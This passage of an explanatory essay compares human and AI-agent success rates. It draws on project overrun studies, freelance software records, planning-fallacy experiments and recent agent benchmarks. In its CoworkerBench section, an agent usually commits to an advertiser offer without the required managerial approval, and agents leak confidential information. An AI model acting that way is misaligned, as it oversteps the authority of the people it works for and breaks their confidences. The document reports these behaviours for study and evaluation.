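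The dispute matters here because the size of an overrun depends on which earlier figure you compare with the final cost. Suppose engineers first estimate a bridge at $100 million. The government approves it at $120 million, signs a contract at $150 million after adding two lanes, and finally pays $165 million. The overrun is 65% from the first estimate, 38% from the approved budget and 10% from the contract price. All three figures are correct, but an average that mixes them would not show the typical overrun from any one stage.

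Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, reply that good practice means defining overrun consistently and using all valid data, unlike studies that mix baselines and price levels, remove outliers or sample projects idiosyncratically. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, disagree and maintain that the data behind the psychological explanation rest on "methodological artifacts".

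Flyvbjerg's side is right that a record should use one starting point, and the date of the decision to build is sensible for judging whether that decision was well informed. But it's a poor starting point for judging how well people did the work, because the project can change after that date. Some of the bridge's extra money paid for two extra lanes. If the accounting firm's client buys five shops in mid-March, its bookkeeper will need more hours than planned, but that isn't a failure of bookkeeping. An agent in a test normally faces a task that stays the same, so even an undisputed overrun rate would be weak evidence of how often people fail at such tasks.

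### How the definition changes software failure rates

Surveys of software projects show the effect of definitions more clearly, because several cover the same kind of work. Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* collects the main results.

| What counts as failure | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| Cancelled after it started (three peer-reviewed studies) | 9%, 11% and 11.5% |
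| Cancelled, or rated "poor" or "fair" on at least four of five measures (the study with 11.5% cancelled) | 26% |
| Any miss on specification, budget or schedule (various reports) | Typically 50–80% |

The five measures in the middle row are user satisfaction, budget, schedule, product quality and staff productivity. The 11.5% and the 26% describe the same projects, so the 14.5-point difference consists of projects that were finished but turned out badly. Cancellation isn't always a failure. Jørgensen cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's point that a well-run project may lose its purpose when circumstances change, and that finishing it would then be a mistake.

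The Standish Group (1995), an American research company, reported a much higher cancellation rate, which has had far more attention. It reported in its CHAOS study that 31.1% of software projects would be cancelled before completion and that 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates. It counted only 16% as successes. Governments and researchers have quoted these numbers ever since.

In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken could not determine what Standish's 189% figure meant. Standish's publications describe it in one place as the cost relative to the estimate, which would be an 89% overrun, and in another as the overrun itself. Of 50 web documents that quoted the figure, half called it a 189% overrun, while the rest used wordings that imply 89%. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Standish's figure later fell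 from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002, a drop that is probably too large to reflect a real improvement.

A likely explanation is how Standish collected the data. The company says it asked a random sample of IT executives to "share failure stories". By the formula for incomplete records, if the true cancellation rate was 11% and executives were 3.6 times as likely to report a cancelled project as a completed one, the survey would show 31%. Nobody outside Standish can check this, because when Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it selected projects, the company replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.

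Jørgensen and Moløkken also found people using the industry average overrun of 189% to excuse bad results. One report concluded that a project's 146% overrun was not so bad because it was below that average. A consultancy claimed to be among the elite of software developers based on the same comparison. The first project did far worse than the peer-reviewed average of about 33%. Someone who defends a weak agent by citing the statistic that most software projects fail is making the same argument.

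Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object to Standish's definitions. Standish judged success only by whether a project stayed within its estimated cost and time and delivered at least the estimated functionality, so finishing far under budget was as good as finishing on budget. An organization can do well on that measure by padding every estimate. One whose cost estimates are too high as often as too low will go over budget half the time, even if its estimates are the most accurate in the industry. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the figures did not reflect how those projects had gone.

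Budzier found that 50% of projects keep to budget, which by itself is about what unbiased estimates would produce. The evidence of a problem is the size of the overruns and the rarity of projects that are both on budget and on time.

More recent surveys still disagree. Varajão and Trigo's *Assessing IT Project Success* quotes the 2020 CHAOS report, which classed 31% of projects as successful, 50% as "challenged" and 19% as failed. In the paper's own survey, 193 IT project managers each rated a completed project on a seven-point scale, and 90% of the projects scored above the midpoint. The managers were mostly rating their own work, and the survey excluded cancelled projects. But they also reported that 86% of clients went on to buy support, maintenance or another project, which supports some of their optimism. In PMI (2025), stakeholders viewed just over half of projects as successful.

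These surveys can all be roughly accurate about what they measured. Many projects run late, disappoint someone and still end up in daily use. Counting all such projects as failures is much stricter than the standard most employers apply to their staff, and it would be odd to be that strict only with people or only with agents.

### Small paid jobs

Small software jobs for strangers are a better model for most of what people ask agents to do than railways or government IT systems. Jørgensen analyzed 785,325 such jobs, dating from 2001 to 2012, from vWorker, an online marketplace where developers bid for jobs that clients posted. The average price was $146. Most of the developers worked alone or in small companies. Nearly all worked for a fixed price, and the client did not have to pay if the work was too poor.

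Clients or developers cancelled 11.1% of the jobs after work had started, which is close to the peer-reviewed rates for ordinary software projects. Jørgensen counted a job as failed if it was cancelled or if the client rated it 3 out of 10 ("poor") or lower, the score that vWorker told clients to use for a failure. By that definition, 14% failed, and the rate barely changed from year to year.

This measures client acceptance, and it probably misses a good deal of bad work. Jørgensen notes that some clients would have recorded a failure if they had tested the software better. Some clients who gave scores of 8 or 9 left comments showing that they were quite dissatisfied. Others apparently preferred to leave no score, since developers who had done jobs before but had never received a rating failed 27% of the time. As with the bookkeeper whose clients sent back 10% of the accounts, nobody checked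 the accepted work for errors.

The 14% also covers jobs with very different risks of failure. Jørgensen built a statistical model that used only facts known at the start of a job, fitted it to jobs up to 2008, and tested it on later ones. Jobs with a predicted failure risk below 10% failed 3% of the time, compared with 32% for jobs with a predicted risk between 40% and 50%, and 53% for those between 70% and 80%. The human failure rate can therefore vary more than tenfold within this one marketplace, depending on which jobs are used as the reference class.

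The strongest predictor was whether the client had hired the developer before. Having done so cut the odds of failure by 83%. A tenfold higher price nearly doubled the odds, and choosing a cheap bid also raised them. A low rate of past failures by either the client or the developer roughly halved the odds.

*Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*, by Jørgensen, reports a much higher failure rate for a narrower selection of jobs from the same marketplace. Of 8,571 fixed-price jobs that cost more than $1,000 and attracted at least two bidders, 38% failed by the same definition. Jørgensen set the minimum price to exclude "toy" jobs, such as students' programming assignments. Requiring two bidders removed jobs for which the client had invited only one developer, probably someone who had already done good work for them. Jørgensen attributes much of the difference in failure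 rates to the bidder requirement.

A rough calculation from the odds ratios supports the explanation. In the full data, 43% of jobs were between a client and a developer who had worked together before. If those jobs had 17% of the odds of failure of the others, an overall failure rate of 14% implies that about 4% of them failed, compared with about 21% of jobs between strangers. Multiplying the strangers' odds by 1.91, Jørgensen's figure for a tenfold higher price, raises their failure rate to about 34%, which is close to 38%. However, the calculation ignores other differences between the two groups, and the narrower selection still contains some repeat clients.

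Both 14% and 38% are real failure rates for freelance programmers, but neither is a general human failure rate. The 14% describes a marketplace full of small jobs, many of them for returning customers. The 38% is more relevant to a client who has a larger job and must choose among strangers, but it comes from only about 1% of the jobs. It is also more tempting to quote in defense of an agent, because a higher human failure rate makes the agent look better by comparison.

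### Six developers and one specification

Marketplace records can't separate the difficulty of the jobs from the skill of the developers, because each developer does different work. To avoid this problem, Jørgensen paid six vWorker providers in 2012 to build the same database system from the same 11-page specification. The six came from 16 bidders, whose prices ranged from $99 to $15,660. All six had an average client rating above 9.5 out of 10, relevant experience and an acceptable proposal. Jørgensen acted as an ordinary client and ran the same predefined acceptance tests on every delivery.

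| Provider | Price | Estimated hours | Actual hours | Errors found in acceptance tests | Of which major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412 | 43 | 29 | 20 | 4 |
| B | $799 | 65 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| C | $1,250 | 136 | 187 | 25 | 7 |
| D | $2,177 | 340 | 242 | 30 | 7 |
| E | $5,177 | 180 | 527 | 40 | 16 |
| F | $5,684 | 334 | 474 | 27 | 5 |

A major error was one that made the application unfit for release or left it far from what the specification required. Each of the six providers had several major errors in acceptance testing. If an evaluator had judged only the first deliveries, as in many tests of agents, the human success rate would have been 0%. The providers corrected their errors, and the hours in the table include that work.

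Provider E took 18 times as long as provider A and left four times as many major errors. E had a perfect client rating of 10.0, though from only four jobs. A was the cheapest and the best, with the most readable code, but Jørgensen admits that a cautious client would probably have rejected its bid as suspiciously low. A human baseline based on one of these providers would depend mostly on which one the evaluator happened to hire. Six providers are too few to estimate how often such extremes occur, but they show that people with high client ratings can perform very differently.

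The table also shows that a fixed price can hide an overrun. Four of the six needed more hours than they had estimated, and the average overrun in hours was 40%, mostly because of E. The client paid the agreed price in every case, so its accounts would show no cost overrun.

Jørgensen advises clients to test developers on a piece of the real work before hiring them. vWorker had recently introduced such a scheme, which paid each bidder to build the first part of the software and let the client pick the best. None of the 176 jobs that used it had failed. The true failure rate could still be around 2% with a sample of that size, and the scheme may have attracted unusually careful clients and confident developers. Even so, the contrast with the 14% failure rate suggests that an evaluator who screens human participants on similar tasks will get a much higher success rate than one who hires from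 profiles and ratings.

### Comparing these rates with an agent's

People judge programming agents by the record of large software projects, because "most software projects fail" sounds as though it were about the same kind of work. The accounting firm's second partner judged a bookkeeping agent by that record too, but hardly anyone else would.

A project usually consists of many tasks, and people can do nearly all of them well and still miss the project's target. Suppose a project has 50 tasks, each of which succeeds or fails independently, and the project fails if any task does. For 86% of such projects to succeed, people must get each task right 99.7% of the time. An agent that failed 14% of the individual tasks would complete only about one such project in 2,000. In real projects, someone usually notices a failed task and does it again, so the difference is smaller, but a 14% project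 failure rate still shouldn't be used as a failure rate for tasks.

Overruns have no direct equivalent for most agents, because they are measured against estimates that people made. If planners had doubled every estimate, many overruns would have disappeared without anyone working faster. An agent that nobody has asked for an estimate has none to exceed, so the absence of overruns would reveal nothing about its performance. A fair comparison would give people and the agent the same limit on time or money, set by someone else, and count how often each produced acceptable work within it.

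The vWorker freelance data avoid some of these problems. The jobs were small and paid, each was done by one developer or a small team, and the outcome was mostly whether the client accepted the work. These data are therefore the most relevant of these records for tests that give agents real freelance jobs, such as the Remote Labor Index. But a grader in such a test may inspect an agent's work more closely than a client would, and some accepted freelance work would fail that inspection too. Correcting for this would lower the human success rate and reduce the agent's shortfall relative to humans.

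Problems with clients bias the comparison in the other direction. A client's past failures predicted trouble about as well as a developer's, so some of the 38% failure rate was probably due to clients who wrote vague instructions, asked for the impossible or stopped answering messages. The designers of a good agent test remove most of these problems beforehand by checking that the instructions are clear and the task is possible. Human freelancers would presumably fail less often under those conditions too, so comparing the 38% with an agent's failure rate on such a test makes the agent's shortfall look too small.

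## Experiments on how people plan and estimate their work

A project can overrun because the work went badly or because the forecast was too low, and project records rarely show which. Psychologists can learn more by asking people to predict when they will finish ordinary tasks and then recording when they do. Many of these studies have found a planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own task will go better or faster than similar past tasks did.

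### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They blamed the "internal approach" to prediction, in which planners work through the parts of the project at hand. In the external approach, planners use a base rate, which is how long such projects usually take.

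The internal approach can produce a forecast that is too short even when the planner judges each part sensibly. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but small risks add up, as they do in a project with many tasks. Ten independent 7% risks give about a 52% chance of at least one delay, so a planner who dismisses each one as unlikely will probably miss the date.

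Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses when they would submit. Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Forecast | Average predicted days | Students who finished by then |
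|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates. That average excludes four students who had not submitted two semesters later. Still, students who predicted a later date generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

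In a second study, 62 students predicted when they would finish academic projects that had outside deadlines. Only 39% finished by the date they predicted, but 81% met the deadline, so most of those who missed their predicted date still handed the work in on time.

### Why the forecasts are too early

Buehler and colleagues proposed that people predict when they will finish a task by picturing themselves carrying out their plan, and that they neglect similar cases from the past. They asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Of the students' thoughts, 71% were about plans for the project, 3% were about possible future problems, and 1% were about past problems. This fits the theory, but students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past.

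An experiment with a computer tutorial provides stronger evidence. Students who got no special instructions predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments, and still finished a day later than they predicted. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Recalling past assignments made little difference by itself. The third group both applied their past experience to the new task and imagined a less optimistic outcome, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

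Another possible explanation for low estimates is that people give them knowingly, to look good or win approval. In one study, Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the researchers would check their forecasts, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Students were also about 70–74% sure of meeting their forecasts, but only about 40% did. Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. A reader's comment on LessWrong's *planning fallacy* page quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which anonymous forecasts showed no bias, which would support this explanation, but that report is third-hand. Deliberate understatement therefore seems unlikely to explain the students' errors. However, the students had little to gain from a low figure, so it could still explain a good deal of the error when a ministry wants its railway approved.

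According to *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008), the bias grows when people have a reason to finish quickly and shrinks when they have a reason to forecast accurately. Wishful thinking and deliberate understatement would both produce that pattern.

People may also remember past tasks as quicker than they were, but the students' memories don't fit this explanation well. They recalled finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, yet forecast that they would finish the tutorial about four days before its deadline. In a class survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. These are memories of dates, though, and people might remember when they handed in an essay but still misjudge how many hours it took.

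Choosing the lowest bid can produce overruns even when forecasters are unbiased. Suppose five freelancers estimate a 100-hour job at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 hours. Their average is right, but a client who picks the lowest estimate gets a 43% overrun in hours. This can't explain late theses, since nobody chose the students for predicting early finish dates. But it probably adds to the overruns in records of competitive bidding, so those records are weak evidence about how well people estimate.

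### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from past cases and adjust for the case at hand. Their example is an editor predicting the sales of a new book:

1. Choose a reference class. Books by the same author may be too few, and all hardcover novels too varied, so the editor might use books on the same topic.
2. Find out how that class did. Here, the average book sold 4,000 copies.
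3. Make an intuitive estimate for this book. The editor says 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable the outcome is. The editor expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.
5. Move the estimate toward the average. The result is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

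*Planning for the planning fallacy* explains that Flyvbjerg and others later simplified the method by comparing predicted with actual costs across a large sample of past projects. The same approach works for hours. Suppose the accounting firm expects to spend 20 hours moving a client to new software. In its last ten moves, the actual hours divided by the estimated hours were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.0. The median is 1.25, so a realistic forecast is 25 hours. Eight of the ten moves took no more than 1.5 times their estimate, so a manager who wants to be about 80% sure should allow 30 hours. Ten moves is a small sample, though, and a move that runs past 30 hours could run far past it, since one of the ten took three times its estimate.

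The evidence that such methods improve forecasts is modest. Kahneman and Tversky said that their procedure had not been systematically evaluated. The tutorial experiment tested a related idea, and the students who applied their past experience no longer erred in one direction. But their estimates were off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students given no instructions. Some had become too pessimistic. Using past cases might therefore help a firm that needs its forecasts to balance out over many jobs, but do little for a client who wants to know when one job will be done.

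### METR's trial of software developers

The students forecast when they would finish, which depends on their other commitments as well as on the task. The tutorial took about an hour of work, but students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average, and those with a two-week deadline after 9.1 days. Evaluations of agents usually need the hours of work rather than the completion date, and METR measured those hours in a trial.

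In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for that task. When it was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. All developers earned $150 an hour, reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

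The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Their memory of the work was about as wrong as their forecast, so memory errors more plausibly explain bad estimates of hours than bad estimates of dates.

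Their forecasts for work without AI were much better. They expected those tasks to take 106 minutes on average, and the tasks took about 100, a figure implied by the study's overall average of two hours per task and its unadjusted gap of 34% between the two groups. Tasks with AI allowed took about 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87. The developers therefore showed the planning fallacy only when they had to predict the effect of a fairly new tool, and not on short tasks of a kind they had done for years. Kahneman and Tversky describe a similar exception in weather forecasters, whose confidence in their predictions of the next day's temperature was about right, and attribute it to repetition and prompt feedback.

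The 100-minute figure may be slightly low because developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard, so the sample again favors tasks that succeeded. Developers also chose which tasks to submit. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

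That problem became worse in METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers did not join the study at all, and METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size.

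The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work.

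### What wrong time estimates do to an evaluation

Many benchmarks, including GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, describe or value a task by how long experts say it would take a person. If those estimates are too low, the agent is compared with a human baseline that is faster than real workers are.

Suppose experts estimate that closing a client's set of accounts takes a bookkeeper four hours, but it really takes six. Running the agent and checking its work takes two hours of staff time per set, and a bookkeeper has to redo the 40% of sets that the agent gets wrong. If *t* is the bookkeeper's time per set, using the agent saves the firm *t* − (2 + 0.4*t*) = 0.6*t* − 2 hours per set. The true saving is 1.6 hours, but the experts' estimate gives only 0.4, so an estimate that is a third too low understates the saving by three-quarters. If the experts had estimated three hours, the agent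 would have appeared to waste time.

Low time estimates also make human labor look cheaper than it is, and they understate the length of the longest human task that an agent can complete. METR's time horizons are less affected where they use measured human times. A time limit based on a low estimate could fail human testers who would have done the job well with another hour. That would lower the human success rate and make the agent look better by comparison.

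Underestimating how long tasks take people doesn't affect success rates measured without a time limit, or blind comparisons of the quality of finished work. The agent still closes 60 sets of books out of 100 correctly, and its relative shortfall is the same whether the bookkeeper needs four hours or six. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the ranking of agents and the growth rate of the task lengths they can handle also stay the same. This no longer holds if experts underestimate long tasks more than short ones, because the long tasks then get too little weight.

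It is also unclear whether experts' estimates are too low. The planning fallacy is about how long people think their own tasks will take, but an expert who writes a benchmark task often estimates someone else's time. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicted that other students would take 8.5 days on average to finish the tutorial, and the students took 6.8. Evaluators therefore can't correct experts' estimates by adding a standard 50% to each one, and would do better to time people on a sample of the tasks.

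### Agents' forecasts of their own work

Agents also make poor forecasts about themselves, but the direction of the error depends on what they are forecasting. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

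| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that control agents in physical or simulated surroundings. The models generally predicted near-complete success beforehand, lowered their forecasts as they worked, and at the end still overestimated how much they had completed.

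In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could do about half of them. Some models learned from failure to turn down more work and made more money, but all of them still predicted success more than half the time.

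Unlike people, agents tend to overestimate how long their work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated their own task times by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three newer agents on 222 tasks and found that between 63% and 83% of their forecasts were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while their median running times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes. In contrast, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents systematically underestimated their use of tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge.

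Few studies directly compare how well people and language models predict their own performance. Barkan and colleagues cite one by Cash and others, in which language models predicted their own scores about as well as people did, or better. But that study used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, which are very different from work such as monthly accounts.

Separate studies suggest that people and agents may be overconfident to a similar degree. Buehler's students were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, and 37% did. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%. The similarity is partly coincidence, because finishing by a chosen date and writing correct code are different criteria, and Gemini's gap between predicted and actual success was much wider.

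Neither the models' nor the students' confidence was much help in identifying failures. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure, the models had given the success the higher probability in their reviews only 51% to 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In one study, the students' confidence was weakly related to whether they met their forecasts, and in another it was not significantly related. An accounting firm that relied on either kind of worker to flag accounts for checking would miss many of the errors.

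## People doing the same test tasks as agents

Neither workers nor agents judge their own work well, so the best way to learn how often people succeed is to give them the agents' tasks and score their results with the same grader. *AppSci-Bench* points out that few developers of agent tests do this. Those who do report human scores from 6% to 95%, and much of that range comes from differences in working conditions and scoring rules.

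### Professionals in a simulated office

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison, gave agents and people a day's work in a simulated company. An AI model plays the coworkers, who send emails and make requests that sometimes conflict. Tasks such as updating a schedule or answering a customer are easy in themselves, but it is hard to know whose approval is needed and what not to share. In one task, the worker runs a television station's schedule and must rearrange the listings after a network broadcast displaces a local show, but may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got this right in one of three runs and made the offer without approval in the other two.

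An AI judge grades each workday against a list of checks, each covering one thing the worker must or must not do. The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, and a workday passes only if it meets all of its checks. On a single run, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of workdays. Of the tasks with three graded runs, it passed 50.0% all three times.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 54 American professionals in business and financial operations, with five to ten years of experience. After two practice days with feedback, they worked at the same simulated desk as the agents, with the same coworkers and judge. They were paid $100 per workday, plus up to $50 for the checks they met, with no bonus for finishing early. A run of Astra 6.2 cost $2.28, and this price difference helps explain why human baselines are rare.

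In the main experiment, 21 of the professionals did the same eight tasks, four tasks alone and four with a chat assistant based on Astra 6, an earlier model. The assistant could read and send messages for them but could not open spreadsheets or documents.

| Who did the eight tasks | Checks met | Workdays fully passed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the Astra 6 assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
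| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The agent score to compare with people's 6.2% is 54.0%, which covers the same eight tasks. The 68.2% covers all 100 tasks, and these eight are harder for Astra 6.2 than most. Astra 6.2 scored 48 points higher than the people who took the test, but it would appear to be 46 points behind if people were assumed to always pass.

Because a single missed check fails the whole workday, Astra 6.2 passed almost nine times as many workdays as people working alone, though it met only twice as many checks. The participants did about two-fifths of what the job required, which is much better than their 94% failure rate suggests.

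The assistant raised the share of checks a person met by an average of 20 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 27), and 19 of the 21 people did better with it. This result is fairly strong because each person worked both with and without the assistant at the same desk. People with the assistant also fully passed more workdays than either people alone or Astra 6 alone, even though Astra 6 alone met more checks. Models fail these eight tasks mostly on judgment, so the human partner may have supplied some of the judgment Astra 6 lacked.

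Professionals working with the assistant did worse on a broader set of tasks. In a second experiment, the other 33 professionals each did three tasks from a set of 28, always with the assistant. They fully passed 19.8% of workdays, while Astra 6 alone passed 46.5% and Astra 6.2 alone passed 76.9%. Many of these tasks relied on files that the assistant couldn't open, so the result may be due more to the assistant's missing tools than to teamwork.

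### Where agents led and where they didn't

Barres and colleagues also compared people with the average of eleven models, check by check. They divided the checks into three groups. A worker can pass a technical check, such as getting the figures right, alone and with the materials provided. An organizational check depends on other people, as when a decision belongs to someone else. The third group consists of organizational checks on discretion and fairness, which cover keeping confidences and treating colleagues decently.

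| Type of check | People | Average agent | Astra 6.2 | Average agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% | 26 points |
| Organizational, except discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% | 1 point |

These human figures come from 186 workdays. People had the assistant on 126 of those days, so the figures don't measure people working alone. The discretion row is based on only 20 checks, and its 95% interval runs from the average agent doing 11 points worse than people to 15 points better.

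The agents' most common failure of discretion was to reveal a secret while refusing to share it, such as by telling a customer "I can't comment on Dana's resignation," which reveals the resignation. Higher reasoning effort reduced agents' failures to do something required by 30%, but reduced cases of doing something they shouldn't by only 10%.

### Why the human scores are a floor

Barres and colleagues call the participants' scores a lower bound on how well people could do, because the participants were unfamiliar with the company and its clock ran eight times faster than real time.

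The agents were also new to the company and began with the same folder of background material, so the unfamiliar setting doesn't make the test unfair. But it does make the participants poor stand-ins for long-time employees. For only 61 of 254 workdays, participants said they regularly met that kind of situation in their own jobs. These scores are more relevant to a firm comparing an agent with a temp on their first day than to one comparing it with a long-serving bookkeeper.

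The clock, however, ran differently for people and agents. For a person, simulated time passed eight times as fast as real time, and a simulated working day lasted up to one real hour. For an agent, each turn took 30 simulated seconds, however much it read or thought. Astra 6.2 averaged 53 turns per run, or about 27 simulated minutes, which a person would use up in just over three real minutes. A person who spent four real minutes reading a contract used 32 simulated minutes, while an agent that read it in one turn used half a simulated minute.

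The participants' explanations give a rough idea of how much these conditions mattered. They explained why they had missed 286 checks, and said they would have met, or probably met, 204 of them in their own jobs. If the same share held for every check that people working alone missed, their score would rise from 39.6% to about 83%, slightly above Astra 6.2's 79.1%.

That is probably too generous. The participants overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. When explaining why they had missed a check, they most often claimed that they had met it. The study team reviewed 79 of these claims and found that the judge was right or partly right in 73 and wrong in two, and that the check was unfair to the person in the other four. People in their own jobs would probably score between 40% and 83% on these checks, so they could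 be well behind Astra 6.2 or about level with it.

The researchers dropped seven workdays on two tasks that nobody finished, because the tasks needed more spreadsheet edits than people had time to make in the desk software. Counting those workdays as failures would have lowered the human pass rate in the second experiment from 19.8% to 18.4%. Dropping them is a mild form of selection on success, but counting them would have been little better, because it would have blamed people for the software's limits.

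Even if these scores are only a floor, they show that the baseline for capable newcomers under time pressure is below 100%. The fast clock probably lowered people's scores most on work that takes time, such as checking figures. Keeping a secret takes no time, and a person who sends few messages has few chances to leak one. At normal speed, the average agent's 26-point lead on technical checks would therefore probably shrink, while people's discretion score would change less. This makes the near-tie on discretion better evidence than the technical lead of how people and agents compare in general, even though it comes from so few checks.

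### Researchers with AI tools

People scored higher than every agent on *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 140 questions about the simulated workspace of an academic research group. The workspace has about 3,000 messages on the chat service Slack and links to the group's code and documents. Three researchers who had not helped build the test answered the questions in the same environment as the agents and averaged 84.5%. They could use AI tools such as Claude Code.

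The best of the 33 agents was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 80.25%. Only five agents scored above 66%.

| Type of question | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts across several sources | 91% | 71% |
| Recognizing questions with no valid answer | 90% | 90% |
| Summarizing | 82% | 77% |
| Working out who fits a description, such as "free-rider" | 75% | 83% |

People did better than the agents mostly because they were better at finding facts. The agents often found a plausible answer without checking it against the rest of the workspace. For instance, an agent asked for the last meeting between two people might find one in a channel, confirm it from nearby messages and miss a later meeting in another channel.

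The 95% interval for the human average runs from 77% to 92%, so people were clearly better than most agents but perhaps no better than the best one. The agents' settings could also matter, since they ran at medium reasoning effort with 20 minutes per question. When Li and colleagues raised the effort to high for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, its score rose 11 points, which is more than the 4-point gap between people and the best agent.

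The researchers could use AI tools, so their 84.5% is best read as a score for people working with agents. Claude Code scored at most 74% without a person, depending on the model, so the researchers probably contributed a good deal, but we don't know what they would have scored alone. In the simulated office, AI help added 20 points. If it added as much here, the researchers would have scored about 65% alone, below the seven best agents but above all the others. This is only a guess, because searching old messages is different work from managing coworkers.

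### Film students and agent builders

Cao and colleagues found that humans outperformed agents by much more in video editing. Film students editing without AI agents scored 0.95 out of 1 on cutting long videos into short ones, while the best agent scored 0.30. On choosing clips to match a storyboard, the students scored 0.81 and the best agent scored 0.38.

These scores are not success rates. The 0.95 is an average share of the points on a marking scheme of about 30 yes-or-no items, so a video could earn it and still annoy the client. The storyboard score removes the benefit of guessing. With three candidate clips for each slot, it is

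score = (*r* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where *r* is the share of slots with the right clip. The editors therefore chose correctly for about 87% of slots and the best agent for about 59%. The gap is 43 points on the adjusted score and 29 points in clips chosen correctly.

The scoring slightly favors people. The human score for a task is the median of three editors' scores, so if one editor submits an unusable file, the other two still determine the result. An agent's unusable run counts as zero in its average. People also did only a sample of the 100 tasks, though Cao and colleagues chose it to match the full set's mix of difficulty and media. Neither difference could explain more than a small part of the 65-point gap.

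A bigger problem with these figures is that the agents are old. The best agent in the video test ran on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In the simulated office, GPT-5.5 passed 20.3% of workdays, compared with 68.2% for Astra 6.2, which came out seven months later. The editors' scores should still be a fair guide to what film students can do, but the gap between editors and agents is probably out of date.

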